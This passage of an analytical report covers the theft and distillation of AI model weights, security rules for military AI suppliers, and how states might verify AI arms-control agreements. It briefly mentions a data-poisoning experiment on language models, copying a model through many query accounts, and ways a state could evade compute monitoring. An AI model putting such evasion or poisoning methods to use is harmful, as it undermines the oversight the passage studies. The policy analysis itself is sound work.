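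Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, and that it keeps some of its defences secret to make them harder to beat. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that RAND did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it protects its models with several layers of security, including AI tools.

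Anthropic has a point, because an outside assessor could easily miss a secret defence. But Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* describes an August risk report in which the company had already acknowledged that its protections were not enough against sophisticated insiders and state hackers. Anthropic also believed that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of protection. The main finding is therefore well supported, though the exact rating is not. According to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, the Financial Times gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

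In July, former officials had warned Congress about the same weakness. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing covered in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said frontier AI companies were now an obvious target for China's Ministry of State Security. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had fallen behind after 2001 because fighting terrorism took resources away. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, expected AI to help detect human spies as well.

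The witnesses wanted more money and attention for counterintelligence. Defense One's account mentions no newly discovered theft, but it does report that the White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI without setting up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum computing.

### Rules for military suppliers

American defence contractors already have to meet general security rules. In November 2025 the Pentagon began adding Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requirements to new contracts. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information generally have to meet 110 requirements from NIST. RAND includes the same NIST standard among its measures for level 3, so a contractor can comply with the rules and still be an easy target for a state.

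In the defence act of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI that covers weights, source code, data and training methods, and then to put it into contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* explains that the framework must address theft, tampering and poisoned data. It binds suppliers only once it is in their contracts. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a second framework, for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon develops or buys, which will also include security requirements. It isn't due until June 2027.

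The act also bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Officials can make exceptions for purposes such as research and counterintelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Without exceptions, the Pentagon couldn't test the models its rivals use.

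Two more proposals would require suppliers to tell the Pentagon more about themselves. A rule proposed in May 2026 would make many contractors with defence contracts above $5 million disclose foreign ownership, though it would exempt most commercial products (National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026)). A Senate bill from September would make the largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and protect model weights. These suppliers would also have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security (The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026)). The bill would not set a minimum level of protection.

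Other governments rely mostly on broader laws. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The act exempts AI that is only for military use, so it covers a commercial model that an army might adapt but not the army's own version. Britain sets cyber security standards for defence suppliers according to the risk of each contract. Its National Security Act of 2023 made it a crime to obtain trade secrets for a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Chinese companies need a secrecy qualification for classified weapons work, and China's revised counter-espionage law of 2023 protects any data related to national security. The British and Chinese rules set no special standard for model weights.

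### What protection costs

Anthropic has given the clearest example of how security work can delay AI development. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work, had fixed over 18,000 security issues and was replacing outside software with its own.

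At the rate of progress METR has recently measured, the length of tasks that the best models can manage grows by about 30 percent in six weeks. Anthropic may lose less than that, because its other research continues. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders can check neither the original training date nor the new one. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus had mentioned a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

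Staff vetting is costly partly because spies are rare. Suppose five of a company's 10,000 employees are spies, and its vetting catches 90 percent of spies but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It will flag four or five spies and about 200 innocent people. The company then has to investigate all of them, and some may leave.

Suspicion tends to fall on foreign-born staff, but American AI research relies heavily on them. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. Full government clearance normally requires American citizenship, so a laboratory that required clearance for all staff would lose many of its best people, and some might go to work for a rival.

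The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, shows how a hunt for spies can go wrong. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, partly because many accused hackers lived in China and never came to court. Many of the later cases were against academics accused of hiding ties to China, and prosecutors dropped several of these cases. When the department ended the programme, it denied that bias had driven its decisions but accepted that the programme's name had created a harmful impression.

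The fear spread well beyond the people charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed roughly 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022. About 42 percent were afraid to do research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, but even if a much smaller share left, the loss would be serious.

Security restrictions can also cut off allies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. The department cited undefined security concerns, so the order may have had little to do with spies, but it applied to British officers as well as Chinese ones. Access returned in July. The United States cut off an ally for longer in 1946,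 when Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, its wartime partner. Britain then built its own bomb, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The Pentagon withdrew old weapons test reports from public view, citing fear of spies. Amodei wants AI companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which would help them find dangerous flaws, but each evaluator would be one more person for a spy to recruit or hack.

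### The case for military-grade security

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, accepts many of these costs for the most dangerous models. He would leave low-risk models alone and require safety tests and secret weights for medium-risk ones. The most dangerous models would run in government-audited data centres, and staff would need security clearances. Arnold has written extensively about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but he thinks companies can't defend themselves against a state. His plan would worsen a problem he has raised himself, because rivals would find it even harder to judge how far American AI had progressed.

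Situational Awareness makes an economic argument for government action. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for better security may lose customers to less careful competitors. If all the companies accept it, none falls behind the others and the country keeps more of its lead.

Whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on how much the measures slow research and how well they work. Let *L* be the lead in months and *D* the number of months lost to security. Let *p* be the chance of a theft without the measures and *q* the chance with them. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the measures preserve more of it on average when

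$$(1-q)(L-D) > (1-p)L.$$

Suppose the lead is eight months and there is a 50 percent chance of a theft that would erase it. Security measures that slow development by 10 percent for a year would shorten the lead by 1.2 months, so they are worthwhile if they cut the chance of theft to about 41 percent or less. A 40 percent slowdown would shorten the lead by 4.8 months, and even perfect security would leave a smaller expected lead than doing nothing. This strongly supports the measures that slow development least, but the case for level 5 depends on how much it would slow development, which nobody has measured. The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which would justify doing more to prevent theft.

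Some people doubt that even the expensive measures would work. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China already gets "nightly downloads" of American AI research but offers no evidence. The essay also cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of human-level AI if stealing them were its top priority, even if private companies ran a crash programme to improve security. The expert thought that only something like a government project could reduce the chance below 10 percent.

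Governments lose secrets too. Hackers took 22 million security clearance files from the American government, and Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall spied from inside Los Alamos, one of the most closely guarded laboratories of its time. But imperfect security is still useful, because models become outdated so quickly that delaying a theft by a year would greatly reduce what the thief gained.

Scientists had a similar argument before the Second World War. In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics, while Leo Szilard wanted to keep fission research from Germany. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that a reactor could use graphite. Germany relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence contributed to that choice. AI researchers have less to gain from secrecy when they find a flaw that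 affects everyone's models. The 2025 experiment with 250 poisoned documents, for instance, gave every army that trains language models a reason to check its data.

### Distillation and open weights

Secure storage doesn't stop the kind of distillation that American agencies described in September, because the copier works from answers that the company sells. Companies can check who their customers are, limit the number of questions per account, search for suspicious patterns and hide the model's full chain of thought. RAND includes limits on use among its measures for level 3, but a determined copier can open more accounts. If each account could ask 1,000 questions a day, 10,000 accounts would need about 15 days to match the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Stricter limits would slow the copier but also frustrate honest customers who use the model heavily.

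An army can largely prevent distillation of its own model by keeping it on a classified network, where outsiders can't query it. But anyone with an account can still query the commercial model it was built from. The company also keeps a copy of the original weights, which may be easier to steal from the company than from the army. The classified network then protects only what the army has added, such as training on secret data.

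The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so spies don't need to steal them, and RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies. Developers should consider the danger before release, because they can't take the model back afterward. An army that builds on such a model can still protect its own data, changes to the model and test results.

Other developers may also publish an equally capable model. Zhipu's open-weight model soon roughly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools, so even perfect protection of Mythos Preview's weights would have kept that ability from other states for only a few months.

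## Can states that spy on each other agree to limits?

States that spy on each other can agree to limits on weapons, and the main Cold War arms treaties depended on spying. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos from space and promised not to interfere with the counting. Nothing comparable exists for military AI. The commitments states had made by the end of 2026 include no way to check that states are keeping them, and the best-developed proposals for checks would work much better for huge data centres than for drones.

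### Why promises need checking

A state that keeps a promise while its rival breaks it may end up worse off than if nobody had promised anything. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, building alone 4 and building together 2. Suppose both promise to hold back, and that inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to build too. Keeping the promise is then the better choice if

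$$3 > 4(1-d) + 2d, \quad \text{that is, if } d > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If building alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than seven in eight cheats. Inspections therefore have to be more reliable when governments believe AI is more decisive.

AI is also hard to check because it is software. Software is much easier to copy than a missile, so a state could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a portable drive. The same model might write code for a bank and plan air strikes. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack may no longer need it after a software update, even though it looks the same. Inspectors could learn more by examining the software, but a spy would want to see it too. Most proposals therefore start with chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

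### How satellites made arms treaties checkable

Before satellites, a request to inspect looked like an attempt to spy. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and Khrushchev dismissed the idea as an espionage plot. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections.

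By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos well enough to count them. That year the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first strategic arms limitation agreement (SALT I) and a treaty limiting defences against missiles. SALT I limited launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, rather than missiles, because satellites could see silos but not spare missiles in a warehouse. Both texts refer to "national technical means of verification", which meant mainly spy satellites, though the United States did not publicly admit to having photographic ones until 1978. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means and not to deliberately conceal things from them, but these protections did not extend to human agents.

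The arrangement caught a violation in 1983, when American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The ban on biological weapons, also signed in 1972, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme in laboratories that looked civilian. Frontier AI falls somewhere between the two cases, since satellites can photograph the big buildings it needs but not what happens inside them.

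Later treaties added on-site inspections. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 a year. It expired in February 2026 without a successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

### Ways to check an AI agreement

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that a state's declared computing was what the state said it was and that the state isn't doing more computing somewhere else. The table compares the main methods. Its judgements about secrets are partly inferred from how each method works.

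| Method | What it could detect | What the inspecting side might learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Chips missing from their declared site | How many chips a site has, and where | Visits and video checks exist; other methods are new |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips and equipment at a known site | The layout, suppliers and weak points | Possible now, but labour-intensive |
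| Measuring power use | Training at a site that declared only everyday use of a model | When and how heavily the site works | Early experiments |
| Recording chips' activity | Work that differs from what the state declared | Models, data and code, if the protection fails | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Repeating parts of a training run | False claims about how a model was trained | Code and data, if the protection fails | Research |
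| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations | Potentially anything the person knows | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Whatever the spies can reach | In use now; hard to prove to others |

Chip tracking is furthest along because the United States already wants it to enforce its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers visits, video inspections and a newer idea, which is to ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips. A buyer who has secretly passed chips to a forbidden customer may be unable to return the ones requested. If a fraction *f* of a large stock is missing and inspectors ask for *n* chips at random, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is

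$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a tenth of the chips were missing, 30 requests would expose the buyer about 96 percent of the time. The paper suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for later treaties. But a buyer accepts these checks to get chips, while under a treaty China would have to accept them on chips it had made itself.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) builds its system around gathering chips into monitored facilities. This would make everything else easier to check, but it would also give each side a list of places to attack if the agreement collapsed.

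Inspections are the most straightforward check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable today, though they take a lot of staff and can't monitor a site continuously. The strictest audits, including surprise visits and taking sample chips apart, are not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist, but argue that more physical access can often replace them. That is true, but getting states to grant that access is a political problem. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. China would have that case in mind if foreigners asked to inspect its data centres.

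### Proving what a computer did

Researchers hope inspectors can check what chips computed without seeing the model. In one approach, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. Inspectors later pick some intervals at random. A small computer that both sides have secured repeats the training for those intervals, starting from the saved weights and using the declared data, and checks that the results match. Repeating 60 of 1,000 intervals would take about 6 percent of the original computing. If the developer had lied about 5 percent of the intervals, this would catch the lie about 95 percent of the time.

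The chips' results can vary slightly even when nobody cheats, so the inspectors have to accept small differences but not large ones. They also need to know that the developer didn't secretly run a second job on the same chips. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a site's measured power use with what the declared work should need. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a related idea by measuring the electric current that feeds an Nvidia H200 chip. That is a useful start, but a treaty would need methods that work on thousands of chips, even when their owner is trying to fool the sensors.

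Each side may also suspect that the other has hidden a flaw in the equipment used to check compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. Someone would still have to work out from the record what the chips did and whether the rules allowed it.

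A state determined to cheat could try to avoid these tools. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a state doing forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then using the results in a permitted training run on its monitored one. A thousand chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts draw 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could use without attracting attention. Users might also disguise forbidden work as something harmless.

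### People and spies as inspectors

Whistleblowers could reveal a secret cluster that no sensor was watching. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. They propose limiting what staff may report and keeping the reports private. Governments would also have to change how they treat whistleblowers, since a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a hidden data centre today could be prosecuted as a spy.

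National intelligence agencies don't need permission to check on other countries' military AI, so they already do it. But their findings are hard to use in a dispute. If American spies found a banned project in China, the US government would have to choose between publishing the evidence, which might expose an agent, and asking other countries to take its word.

The Cold War promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring would carry over only partly to AI. Two governments could agree not to hide data centres from satellites or heat sensors, but neither would agree to let foreign hackers into its laboratories, because hackers who can measure a model can often steal it.

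These methods also miss much of military AI. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Training a drone's vision model takes far less computing power, and so does adapting a finished language model for an army. States could perhaps verify compliance with a limit on training new frontier models, but not with a limit on how many drones choose their own targets.

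### What states have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries' leaders had said this jointly. The statement doesn't provide for inspections, and satellites can't show whether a person or a program would give the order. Both governments still have good reason to keep to it, because neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

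Broader declarations have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, about as many endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. In February 2026, at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI weapons and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, declined even though the principles were not binding.

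On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. They were reviewing a convention on particularly harmful conventional weapons, and all 128 parties to it had to consent. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened overnight. The draft at about 2 a.m. called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3.30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

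Løvold, who wants a binding treaty, blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but most of his account covers Russian objections. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. It also says China was open to a new protocol.

The experts now have two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Because the experts decide by consensus, Russia can block a binding text again. Supporters could leave the convention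 and write their own treaty, as they did with the ban on cluster munitions in 2008, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

### The American and Chinese talks

Washington and Beijing both refused to sign in Spain, but they twice agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though China's foreign ministry still wrote "AI".

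The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power station by mistake and Beijing took it for an attack. It might be less useful for espionage, because a government that had stolen a model would be very unlikely to use the channel to admit it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model would even count as an incident.

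The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was vaguer, reporting only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Even Bessent's version would change little. Palantir says people already approve every target in Maven, and the limit on major operations would not cover a single drone that attacks a truck by itself.

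The two presidents went ahead with their meeting days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Bessent said the subject did not come up between them.

### Does mistrust rule out a deal?

Baker and colleagues think shared danger can push even bitter rivals to cooperate. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the superpowers had set up a hotline and signed the test ban. An AI disaster or a narrow escape might have a similar effect. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for a rapid move to détente built on AI arms control, without waiting for such an event. He thinks China has rational grounds to fear the American lead and might try to take control of Taiwan's chip industry before falling further behind.

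Ferguson sees little sign of such a deal, and the history he draws on suggests that one may have to wait until the rivals are roughly equal. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control, partly because Moscow would not accept inspections. They first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. China gives a similar reason today for refusing to join the United States and Russia in talks on nuclear cuts. Its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. China could reasonably object to a limit on AI that left it permanently behind.

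Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, thinks the American lead has made talks easier because Trump feels confident enough to allow them. But he told the Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump gave this prediction some support in November, when he told other Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

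Spying seems a weaker objection to limits than the lack of good ways to verify them. The superpowers spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still signed treaties, and neither had to take the other's word for how many missile silos it had. Talks can also be a legal way to gather intelligence. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials defended the new dialogue with China partly because it would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses. China presumably expects to learn something too, so both sides have reason to attend but reveal little.

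The informal talks that Geist wanted AI researchers to start are known as "Track II" diplomacy, in which the participants don't speak for their governments. Nuclear scientists held similar talks at the Pugwash conferences, which Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left Los Alamos, helped found in 1957. Years before the test ban, Soviet and Western scientists discussed there how to detect nuclear tests.

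American and Chinese specialists have held Track II talks on military AI since 2019, through Brookings and Tsinghua University. Such groups can define "human control" or test a power sensor together without committing either government. But the researchers who know most about frontier models are now the ones counterintelligence officers least want at conferences with foreigners. China has reportedly told some of them not to visit the United States.
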